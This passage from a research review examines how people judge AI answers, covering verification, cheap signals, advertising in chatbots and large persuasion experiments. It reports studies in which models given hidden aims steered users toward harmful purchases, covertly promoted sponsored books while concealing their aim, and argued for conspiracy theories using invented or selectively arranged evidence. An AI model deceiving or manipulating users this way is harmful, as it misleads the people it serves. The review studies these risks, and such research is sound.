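which is a probability of about 93%, barely higher than before. If a separate source also confirmed 95% of the correct answers but only 10% of the wrong ones, its agreement would raise the probability to about 99%.

Wei and Shang distinguish between trying to check an answer, checking it well and reaching a justified conclusion. They describe a study from late 2023 in which 15 students completed two academic tasks using GPT-3.5. The tasks contained plausible falsehoods, and although the students could question the model again or consult other sources, seven failed the first task. The sample is too small to give a reliable failure rate, and the model is now very old, but the study shows that people can check an answer and still miss the error.

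People also check selectively. Wei and Shang describe interviews with 12 people who knew a lot about AI. Whether they checked depended on the stakes, how familiar the subject was, how much effort checking would take and whether they would have to answer for mistakes. In another study in the review, people who understood how language models work reported more fact-checking, but some kinds of confidence in using AI were associated with less. These associations come from self-reports, so they do not show that learning about language models makes people better at checking.

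The review also covers research on 315 conversations in which students could follow or ignore ChatGPT's guidance on quiz questions. Some students followed correct guidance and still answered incorrectly. A reader therefore has to both check an answer and understand it to use it well.

Researchers still know little about whether successful checking leads people to rely on the right answers. None of the 14 studies that Wei and Shang examined closely measured both whether students' checks succeeded and whether the students then accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones. Looking outside the chatbot does not guarantee a successful check. A web page adds independent evidence only if its author knows the subject and did not copy the claim from the same source, so a reader who cannot judge the claim herself has to judge the page.

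## Judging the speaker's competence, motives and accountability

When a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes need replacing, she usually can't check for herself, so she has to decide whether he is both competent and benevolent. He is benevolent enough if he will tell her the truth even when a lie would earn him more. Neither quality makes up for a lack of the other. An expert who wants to sell an unnecessary repair is especially hard to resist, because he knows how to make it sound urgent.

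People adjust their trust to the topic and to what the speaker stands to gain. Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Beware of vested interests*, give the example of an oil company's lobbyist. Listeners may doubt her when she denies global warming. They have less reason to suspect her motives when she talks about quantum physics, though they may wonder how much she knows about it. If she says global warming is happening, they will probably believe her, because saying so goes against her employer's interests.

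People apply similar caution to scientists. Gierth and Bromme cite large surveys in Germany, Sweden and Australia in which people found research less credible if companies had funded it or carried it out. In experiments that varied an expert's employer, participants thought scientists who worked as lobbyists were more manipulative and had less integrity than publicly funded scientists. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites further studies, from several fields, in which people paid attention to others' incentives.

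### Does suspicion improve judgement?

A listener who distrusts a paid expert could believe him less whatever he says, but she would do better to examine his evidence more carefully.

There is some evidence that people are better at spotting faulty reasoning when they have less reason to trust the speaker. Gierth and Bromme describe an experiment by Copeland and two co-authors in which participants read conclusions that two people had drawn from a survey of a small town and judged whether each followed logically. Participants rejected faulty conclusions more often when they came from a corrupt politician than when they came from a respected member of the community. They accepted sound conclusions about equally often from either, so they weren't just rejecting whatever the politician said. A second experiment found a similar difference between a non-expert and a professor. But when Boucher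 repeated the work, this effect of expertise appeared only among people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking.

Gierth and Bromme tested whether a financial motive has the same effect. They used tables of results that people often misread. In one example, 98 patients recover on drug A and 49 do not, while 63 recover on drug B and 21 do not. Many people favour drug A because 98 is the largest number, but only 67% of its patients recover, compared with 75% for drug B.

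In the experiment, 507 people read about a proposed ban on chocolate milk in school canteens. They saw a table from an invented study of milk and memory, then a comment from a fictitious man who misread it. He was either a university scientist, a spokesman for a public health insurer or a lobbyist for a chocolate-milk producer. In each role, he told some participants that the results favoured chocolate milk and others that they favoured plain milk.

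When the speaker was a lobbyist, participants' odds of reading the table correctly were 2.3 times as high when he defended his employer's product as when he argued against it. His position made no clear difference when he was a scientist or an insurer's spokesman. The lobbyist's motive helped people with good numerical skills most, presumably because suspicion is of little use to someone who can't work out the percentages. Participants who read the table correctly were more inclined than the others to accuse the speaker of deliberate deception, but only when he was a lobbyist promoting chocolate milk.

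The result for the lobbyist comes from 107 people and a one-sided test (*p* = 0.03), and the researchers did not test whether it differed from the results for the other two roles. They also excluded the 42% of the original sample who could not correctly identify the man's job afterwards. Knowing a speaker's motive may therefore improve people's reasoning, but many people don't notice who is speaking unless something draws their attention to it.

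### Answering for what one says

A listener can also trust a speaker because the speaker will have to answer for what he says. If a colleague says that a client has definitely signed a contract, he commits himself to that claim. Others may rely on it to order materials, and they will blame him if he is wrong. If he says only that he thinks the client has signed, they will blame him less for a mistake, but they may also wait for confirmation before ordering.

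Confidence is persuasive partly because it puts the speaker's reputation at risk. In experiments by Elizabeth Tenney and her co-authors, a witness who made a mistake lost more credibility if they had been confident about it than if they had been hesitant. The risk of losing credibility can deter people from lying, and it also gives them a reason to sound certain only when they are, so listeners can learn something from how confident a speaker sounds.

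A language model has no standing to lose when a user points out a mistake. It can output an apology and then answer the next question in the same confident tone. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), some survey respondents trusted AI health advice less because AI lacks empathy and accountability. Others saw no difference in reliability between AI and health professionals, or trusted AI more.

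The developer has a reputation to protect and customers who can switch to a competitor, so it has reason to prevent errors that users notice and complain about. But an accountant with 40 clients may lose a fortieth of her business if she gives one of them bad advice, whereas a company with hundreds of millions of users will hardly notice if one leaves. A user can therefore infer something from the company's reputation about how good the model's answers are in general, but little about the one in front of her. The company also risks no more on an answer that begins "certainly" than on one that begins "possibly", so the model's tone does not carry the commitment that a person's would.

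Reputation also restrains a company only if people hold it responsible. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people often dismiss an AI system's false claims as technical errors, while the law requires advertisers to disclose sponsorship and answer for their claims.

### Honest non-signals

Maynard thinks accountability is only one of several things a model lacks despite seeming trustworthy. He calls its fluency, helpfulness and lack of visible interest in whether the user believes it "honest non-signals", because they are real but do not indicate what they would in a person.

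Patient help from a person suggests goodwill, because the helper could have spent the time on something else. A model gives up nothing to help, so its patience isn't evidence of goodwill. A person with nothing to gain also has less reason to lie. A model has no self-interest in the human sense, which removes one reason to mislead the user but doesn't give it a reason to get the answer right.

The same problem affects signs of competence. A good doctor will say when a question is outside her speciality and refer the patient to someone else. Maynard points out that models have no equivalent sense of where their knowledge ends, and can answer just as confidently on subjects their training text barely covered.

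People already know how to deal with ordinary cheap talk. Few are impressed when a company calls its coffee the best in town, because any company could say the same and this one wants to sell coffee. Maynard argues that a model's answer is harder to recognise as cheap talk. It looks like the product of knowledge and effort, and nobody is obviously selling anything. It also responds to the user's particular question, which would require attention if a person did it. He cites advertising research suggesting that people become more critical when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. A chatbot's answer looks like help, so it may not make them more critical.

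Maynard does not think lowered vigilance is always harmful. For example, someone who can't afford a lawyer may get reasonable legal information from a chatbot. But he worries that people will carry the habit of accepting a chatbot's answers over to subjects where it is less accurate. He expects the effect to be weaker when people deliberate over an important decision, or when they repeatedly discover a model's errors, although many errors will go unnoticed. He also thinks people might adjust to AI, as they learned to discount advertising during the twentieth century.

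His distinction between hidden and obvious cheapness depends on what the reader knows. To a reader who knows that a model can write a thoughtful-sounding answer in seconds, the answer is much closer to ordinary cheap talk. She may still find it more convincing than she should, because knowing about a bias doesn't always remove it. But his argument is weaker if people can learn that good prose now takes little effort to produce, and that the companies behind the models have their own interests.

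### When application letters became cheap

Employers on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, had to learn that good prose had become easy to produce. Workers there apply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs before and after language models came into wide use. They had a model score the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one addressed the job.

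Before language models, raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation (about three points) improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering her price by $26, on a site where prices in the sample ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to prefer workers who tailored their proposals, because people who spent longer on a proposal generally tailored it better and were also more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Among hired workers, each extra point went with an increase of about 1.7 percentage points in the chance of completing the job with that rating.

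Galdin and Silbert explain this with the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, which resembles Grafen's account of animal displays. In their model, able workers find it easier to put effort into a good proposal, so they do it more often. Employers can see the proposal but not the effort behind it.

In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes a tailored proposal with one click. Proposals had an average score of 5.2 before language models, and those later written with the tool averaged 11.9. Among these, proposals that took workers longer scored lower, so a tailored proposal no longer indicated effort. From spring 2024, the scores of successful proposals also did not predict whether workers would finish the job with a five-star rating.

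Employers then gave less weight to proposals, but perhaps still too much. A better proposal was now worth as much to them as a price cut of about $15, down from $26, although it apparently no longer predicted good work. The comparison is rough because Galdin and Silbert could see how jobs turned out only for workers who had been hired.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analysed 5.8 million applications from the same site in 2023, using a simpler measure of tailoring. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the tool appeared. The fall began in the first month and was larger among employers who had recently hired someone for similar work. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake but may disadvantage newcomers.

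Workers who wrote their own letters also lost out. Employers could not see who had used the tool, and the correlation weakened for letters written without it too. Effort may still have had some value, since workers who spent longer editing the tool's drafts were more likely to receive a job offer.

It is less clear how much the loss of this signal harms hiring. Galdin and Silbert used an economic model to simulate a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages during the months they studied, though they call the result preliminary.

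These findings suggest that readers can notice how little effort machine prose takes. But the employers were well placed to notice, because they compared many letters at once and had their own money at stake. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash usually sees only one answer. The employers also learned only that a polished letter was less informative about the worker, which is easier than learning that a polished answer may be false.

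### Assistants with hidden aims

Users can allow for a hidden interest only if they suspect one. Sabour and colleagues tested what happens when an assistant has a harmful aim that users don't know about. Each of their 233 participants considered three imaginary situations, which were either all purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, or all personal difficulties, such as low self-esteem or a quarrel with a friend.

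Each situation had four options, one that was best for the user and three that were harmful in different ways. One product, for example, looked cheap but needed a subscription that would eventually exceed the user's budget. Participants rated the options, had a conversation of at least ten turns with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then rated them again.

One version of the assistant had instructions to give unbiased help. Another had the hidden aim of steering the participant towards a particular harmful option, and a scoring system that gave it 100 points for success and none if the participant preferred the best option. A third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation techniques. All three had information about the participant's personality.

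| Result | Unbiased help | Hidden aim | Hidden aim with techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal difficulties: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal difficulties: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Purchases: participants who mentioned signs of a hidden aim | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
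| Personal difficulties: participants who mentioned such signs | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

Compared with unbiased help, the hidden aims increased harmful switches by between 0.64 and 0.68 on Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the gap between two percentages. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different percentages for purchases, but these effect sizes match the ones in the table.)

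Giving the assistant the list of techniques did not make harmful switches more common. But in the purchases, more than twice as many participants mentioned signs of a hidden aim when the assistant had the list, so obvious tactics may alert some users. The researchers did not ask directly about ulterior motives, so more participants may have been suspicious than said so. Most participants in every group still called the assistant helpful.

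The choices were hypothetical, and participants might have been more careful with their own money. The products also had no brand names that participants could use to judge them. The experiment did not include a human adviser with the same hidden aim, so it cannot show whether a machine is harder to resist than a person.

### Advertising in chatbot answers

Companies that run chatbots have ordinary commercial motives, and users can sometimes see them. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched advertisements in February, users could avoid them by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day. An advertisement next to an answer reminds the user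 that someone else may be paying for the service, though it does not show that the advertiser influenced the answer.

Influence inside the answer would be harder to spot. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to include advertisements in their answers lowered their performance on some benchmarks by only about 2%, so a user would be unlikely to notice a general decline in quality.

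*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this kind of influence on 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Participants chose a book to receive after the experiment, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so about 20% of participants would have chosen a sponsored book by chance.

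On the search page, which listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book. When a chatbot also listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. The difference was not statistically significant, so the chatbot alone did not measurably change people's choices. But when the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. Only 22.3% of this group said they had noticed any bias, though those who noticed were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

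In another version, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled each sponsored book. 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people discount advice once they know about a commercial interest. This was 5.7 percentage points lower than in the unlabelled version. The difference was not statistically significant, but the true reduction could be about 12 points. The researchers ran the labelled version two weeks later with new participants, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

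Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's reasons for recommending a book. Similarly, many of Gierth and Bromme's participants did not remember the speaker's job, although they had read about it. A reader who learns from a label that someone has paid to promote a book still has to reconsider the praise for it and the criticism of the alternatives.

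When the researchers instructed the model to hide its aim, its influence above chance fell by half, and only 40.7% of participants chose a sponsored book. But fewer participants noticed any bias (14.6%).

The chatbots' descriptions did contain signs of bias. In the openly persuasive version, the model wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books than about unsponsored ones, and it often added warnings or reservations about those. A reader who looks only for exaggerated praise could miss these signs. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had disparaged or neglected the alternatives, although the model's behaviour may have depended on how the conversation was going.

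*Just Ask for a Table* reports that asking for a table, in a user request of about thirty tokens, defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This may work because a table leads the model to give the same information about every product. The study tested only models' responses, so it does not show how many shoppers would think to ask for a table.

The books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment cost no more than $10, and people might examine a pension recommendation more carefully. The researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so choosing a sponsored book did not mean that someone was worse off. When the researchers offered participants a dollar in place of the book, those who had spoken to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep the book as everyone else.

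After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with persuasive chatbots, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search group, the share fell by 1.2 points, which could easily have been due to chance. Users may therefore punish a company for hidden promotion, but only if they find out about it.

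### Turning to AI because people seem biased

Some users may choose an AI adviser because they distrust the human alternatives. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They asked 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia whom they would consult in 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone. The students could choose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest.

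Students chose adults 35% of the time and AI chatbots 28% of the time. They mostly preferred AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones, which suggests they adjusted their trust to the topic. Students who had reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI.

If these students saw AI as more neutral than people, they may have been responding to the lack of visible self-interest that worries Maynard. But the evidence for this is weak. The study was exploratory and involved few students, who had to choose one of the five advisers. A student who distrusted all three kinds of people had only the chatbot and the voice assistant left. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas therefore cannot show that distrust of people increases trust in AI in absolute terms.

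A preference for AI advice may not change what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but that neither changed their behaviour in decisions with real incentives.

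## Evaluating arguments in conversation

Arguments let people learn from speakers they have no particular reason to trust. A driver doesn't need to trust a mechanic who measures her brake pads in front of her and shows her the legal minimum. She can see that the pads are too thin, and she already knows that worn brakes are dangerous. Arguments could be just as useful with a language model, whose competence and instructions are hard to judge from outside, if people can tell its good arguments from its bad ones.

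### Why people reason

According to Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning, published in 2011 and developed in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), people reason mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to judge the arguments others give them. Philosophers have usually treated reasoning as a way for individuals to improve their own beliefs. The theory builds on the idea of vigilance. Vigilant listeners will reject some claims that are true and useful, but if a speaker shows that his claim follows from things a listener already believes, he can convince her without first winning her trust, and both benefit.

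The theory predicts that people will be lazy about their own reasons and demanding about other people's. A speaker can begin with the first argument that comes to mind and look for a better one if his listener objects. The listener has more to lose from a bad argument, so she should examine arguments more carefully.

In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two co-authors tricked people into judging their own arguments. Participants solved some short logic problems and explained their answers. Later they saw the problems again, with someone else's answers and explanations. For one problem, the researchers had switched the explanations, so the participant's own was presented as another person's. Among those who did not notice the switch, more than half rejected their own argument. They rejected invalid arguments more often than valid ones, so they weren't simply disagreeing with whatever another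 person said.

Discussion also helps people solve Wason's puzzle about vowels and even numbers. David Moshman and Molly Geil found that about three-quarters of small groups solved it, compared with fewer than one in ten students working alone. On Mercier and Sperber's theory, groups do better because people recognise a good argument when they hear one. Once someone explains why the card showing 7 matters, the others can see that she is right.

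People examine arguments more carefully when they disagree with them. Kari Edwards and Edward Smith found in 1996 that when an argument went against people's views, they spent longer on it and thought of more objections than when they agreed with it. People may therefore accept a weak argument with little scrutiny if they already half believe its conclusion.

### Thinking of objections

Psychologists call it counter-arguing when people raise objections, aloud or silently, to what someone is saying. Much of people's resistance to persuasion comes from it. In 1976 Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock had students listen to a message about tuition fees while keeping track of marks that flashed on a screen. The more the task distracted them, the more they agreed with a message that used weak arguments and the less they agreed with one that used strong arguments. The distraction seems to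 have kept them from noticing the faults in the weak arguments and the merits of the strong ones.

Counter-arguing can help a listener tell sound arguments from unsound ones, which general scepticism does not. But to counter-argue, she must know something about the subject, have time to think, and feel that objecting is worth the trouble. A conversation with a language model can make each of these conditions harder to meet.

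### How far models move political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions about nine points more than in a control group.

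Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word text, and GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but their study had far fewer participants.

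The researchers also compared possible sources of this persuasiveness:

| Change to the model or its instructions | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |
| Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |

Giving models personal information about the listener made little difference to how persuasive they were, although many people fear that models will tailor messages to each person's weaknesses. Telling models to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to ask about her experiences and listen sympathetically, worked less well than telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Models were most persuasive when they made many claims that could be checked. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

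These claims were often wrong. A model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers judged 81% of them more accurate than inaccurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate.

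When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The inaccuracies may be a side effect of pushing a model to make more claims than it has good evidence for.

Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. *Nature* published experiments by Hause Lin and his colleagues in December 2025. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how, before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by about two to three points out of 100. Science News reports almost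 four points for one candidate's chatbot and about 2.3 for the other's. For comparison, a realistic estimate is that political advertising changes how people vote by less than one percentage point.

The effects were larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, averaging about ten points according to Smithsonian magazine, and in Massachusetts, where a conversation about legalising psychedelic drugs moved opinions by 10 to 14 points. About a third of the effect in the American presidential experiment remained after a month. Chatbots were again most successful when they gave factual information. Those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to remain truthful.

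Participants knew beforehand that an AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The warning did not make them immune to persuasion, although it should have given them a reason to look for objections. The experiments took place in controlled conditions, whereas real campaigns expose voters to many competing messages.

### Models against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can outdo skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whose opinions the persuaders tried to change. In the first three, these people discussed British policies by text with either a person or one of several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without being told which. The researchers compared their changes of opinion with those of people who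 had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
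| Elite debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to provide information | about 12.9 |

The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics themselves. The best performer in each trained group won £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments was clearly more persuasive than the models were on average. Among listeners who began by opposing a policy, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

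During the coaching, 43 of the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved opinion, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their results improved by only one point, which could easily have been due to chance.

Slowing the models down made much more difference. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, whereas the models produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the coached debaters tied with them.

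Models also had an advantage when money was involved. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months after a political conversation, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after four and a half months. The human persuaders were strangers who could only type, so the results don't show how a model would compare with a trusted friend or someone speaking face to face.

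### More claims than a listener can check

The models' speed may explain their success. At full speed they made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed them down. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a listener had an average of 23 seconds per claim, including time for reading and replying. She could notice a claim that contradicted something she knew, but had no time to investigate the rest.

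Several results support the idea that the number of claims matters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. When the researchers slowed the models down, listeners' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell roughly half as much.

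The number of claims could matter for other reasons, though. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little to the persuasive effect, or that a longer list is more likely to include one that appeals to a particular listener. People may also take many claims as a sign of a strong case, although a model can easily produce dozens for either side.

The models' effects kept at least as large a share of their initial size as the human persuaders' did. This seems to count against the theory that people changed their minds because they had no time to think, since earlier research found that opinions formed without much thought tend not to last. The coached debaters' results also fit the theory poorly, because making more claims did not clearly make them more persuasive.

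Confident wording may also help models persuade. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than human persuaders did, which seemed to explain part of its advantage. But in the 2026 experiments, the models used fewer such words than people and were still more persuasive.

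### Objecting less to a machine

Slowing the models down also made them seem more human, which may have affected how hard people argued. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's original opinion, but some participants thought they were talking to a chatbot and others thought it was a person. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued less and were more likely to come round to its view.

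People think of fewer objections that might protect their own view when they argue with an AI than with a person, apparently because they see little point in trying to change its mind. In preliminary studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said that it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance.

This fits Mercier and Sperber's theory well. If people reason largely to convince others, they have less incentive to reason with a partner they think nobody can convince. It could also help explain why slowing the models made them less persuasive, since people may have thought they were dealing with a person and argued back more. The number of claims and how human the partner seemed changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

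Labels on written messages, by contrast, made no significant difference to persuasion in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. Those participants only read a message, so they couldn't argue with its author, whether they thought it was a person or a machine. Tomaino's topics were matters of taste, so that study doesn't show whether people who argue less with a machine miss more of its false claims.

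### Do people resist false arguments better?

A large change of opinion does not by itself show that anyone's defences have failed. Suppose that two groups of listeners each hear equal numbers of sound and unsound arguments. The first group moves 20 points after a sound argument and not at all after an unsound one, while the second moves 10 points after either. Both groups move 10 points on average, so an experiment that records only the average would give the same result for both, even though the first group's defences work perfectly and the second group's do not work at all.

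Researchers therefore have to compare true arguments with false ones. Political opinions are poorly suited to this because most policy questions have no agreed answer. Liu and colleagues instead used a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paid participants for correct answers. For each question, either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer or the wrong one, at random. Human persuaders earned more if they succeeded. Participants knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

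They followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and only 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. This looks like good discrimination, but people who took the quiz alone already answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. A fairer test is how far the arguments moved people from the answers they would otherwise have given:

| Persuader | Correct when working alone | Correct after arguments for the right answer | Correct after arguments for the wrong answer |
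|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 (a second experiment) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

For Claude, the odds of a correct answer when working alone, after true arguments and after false ones were

$$\frac{0.702}{0.298}\approx 2.4,\qquad \frac{0.824}{0.176}\approx 4.7,\qquad \frac{0.551}{0.449}\approx 1.2$$

True arguments doubled the odds and false ones halved them. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over many people and questions, but it suggests participants were little better at resisting false arguments than true ones. Most of their apparent resistance came from what they already knew. The same was true with human persuaders, whose arguments had smaller effects in both directions.

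Participants seemed to become more careful during the quiz. Their compliance with Claude's false arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while compliance with its true arguments did not fall significantly. DeepSeek's results were similar, but compliance with human persuaders did not decline in this way. Participants who had stayed confident of a correct answer while Claude argued against it followed its later advice less often (60.5%, down from 72.6%). Catching the model in an error evidently made them trust it less, though the researchers had not planned this analysis.

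### Conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello and two co-authors reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Many such believers had seemed impossible to persuade by argument, so the result encouraged those who think people respond to good reasons. But the study did not show whether a model could persuade people to believe conspiracy theories just as easily.

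In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. A fact-checking program rated 91% of the theories false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The standard version readily followed the same instructions and had similar effects, of 11.9 and 12.9 points. Neither difference was statistically significant.

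Arguing for the truth did have one advantage in producing large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of participants shifted their belief by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. A sound argument may occasionally settle a question, whereas the models' false arguments more often persuaded people that a theory might have some merit.

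The participants had chosen subjects they were undecided about, so they may have had few objections ready. People who firmly rejected a theory might have resisted much better. Participants who used AI often were harder to persuade in either direction, while those who said they trusted it were easier to persuade.

In a third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. It remained about as effective against conspiracy theories, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but when told to promote them, it raised belief by only 4.6 points. This was partly because it did not try to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations. It often began with accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory instead.

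When the model followed its instructions, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, although only about 6% of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories were clearly false. It misled people by choosing and arranging true facts. Checking each claim does not protect a listener from this, because she also needs to know what the speaker has left out.

Some developers' safeguards can make a large difference. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all successfully promoted conspiracy theories when told they could invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and participants' belief fell by 14 points. Of the claims made in favour of the theories, 89% of Gemini's and 41% of Claude's were false, yet Claude raised belief by 23 points and Gemini by 16. As in the political experiments, making more false claims did not make a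 model more persuasive.

### Faulty logic and false facts

An argument can mislead because its premises are false or because its conclusion does not follow from them. A listener usually needs outside knowledge to notice false premises, but she can sometimes spot bad logic without it. For example, even if a television network did hire a politician's former campaign manager, that doesn't show that the network plans to expand.

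In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found that people notice some faults of this kind. In their experiment, 1,192 Americans rated whether news headlines or trivia statements were true, read a verdict from an AI system and could then change their ratings. For some participants, the verdict came with an explanation by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were deceptive.

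Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and more than deceptive verdicts without an explanation. Deceptive explanations were less convincing when they were illogical. Scoring higher on a short test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people. The researchers selected 28 headlines and 28 trivia statements, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation, so the advantage of the deceptive ones may partly reflect which examples they chose. The explanations were also written by GPT-3, a much weaker model than current ones, which probably make fewer logical mistakes for readers to notice.

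People seem to have much more trouble noticing false facts. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with changes of opinion and with the feeling of having learned something. The models' advantage over human persuaders was slightly smaller with better-informed listeners, but still clear.

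People do respond when someone else supplies the objections. After the conversations promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them, then used another model to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about six points below its level before either conversation. Since these participants had responded similarly to true and false arguments, some of the improvement may have come from hearing the truth last.

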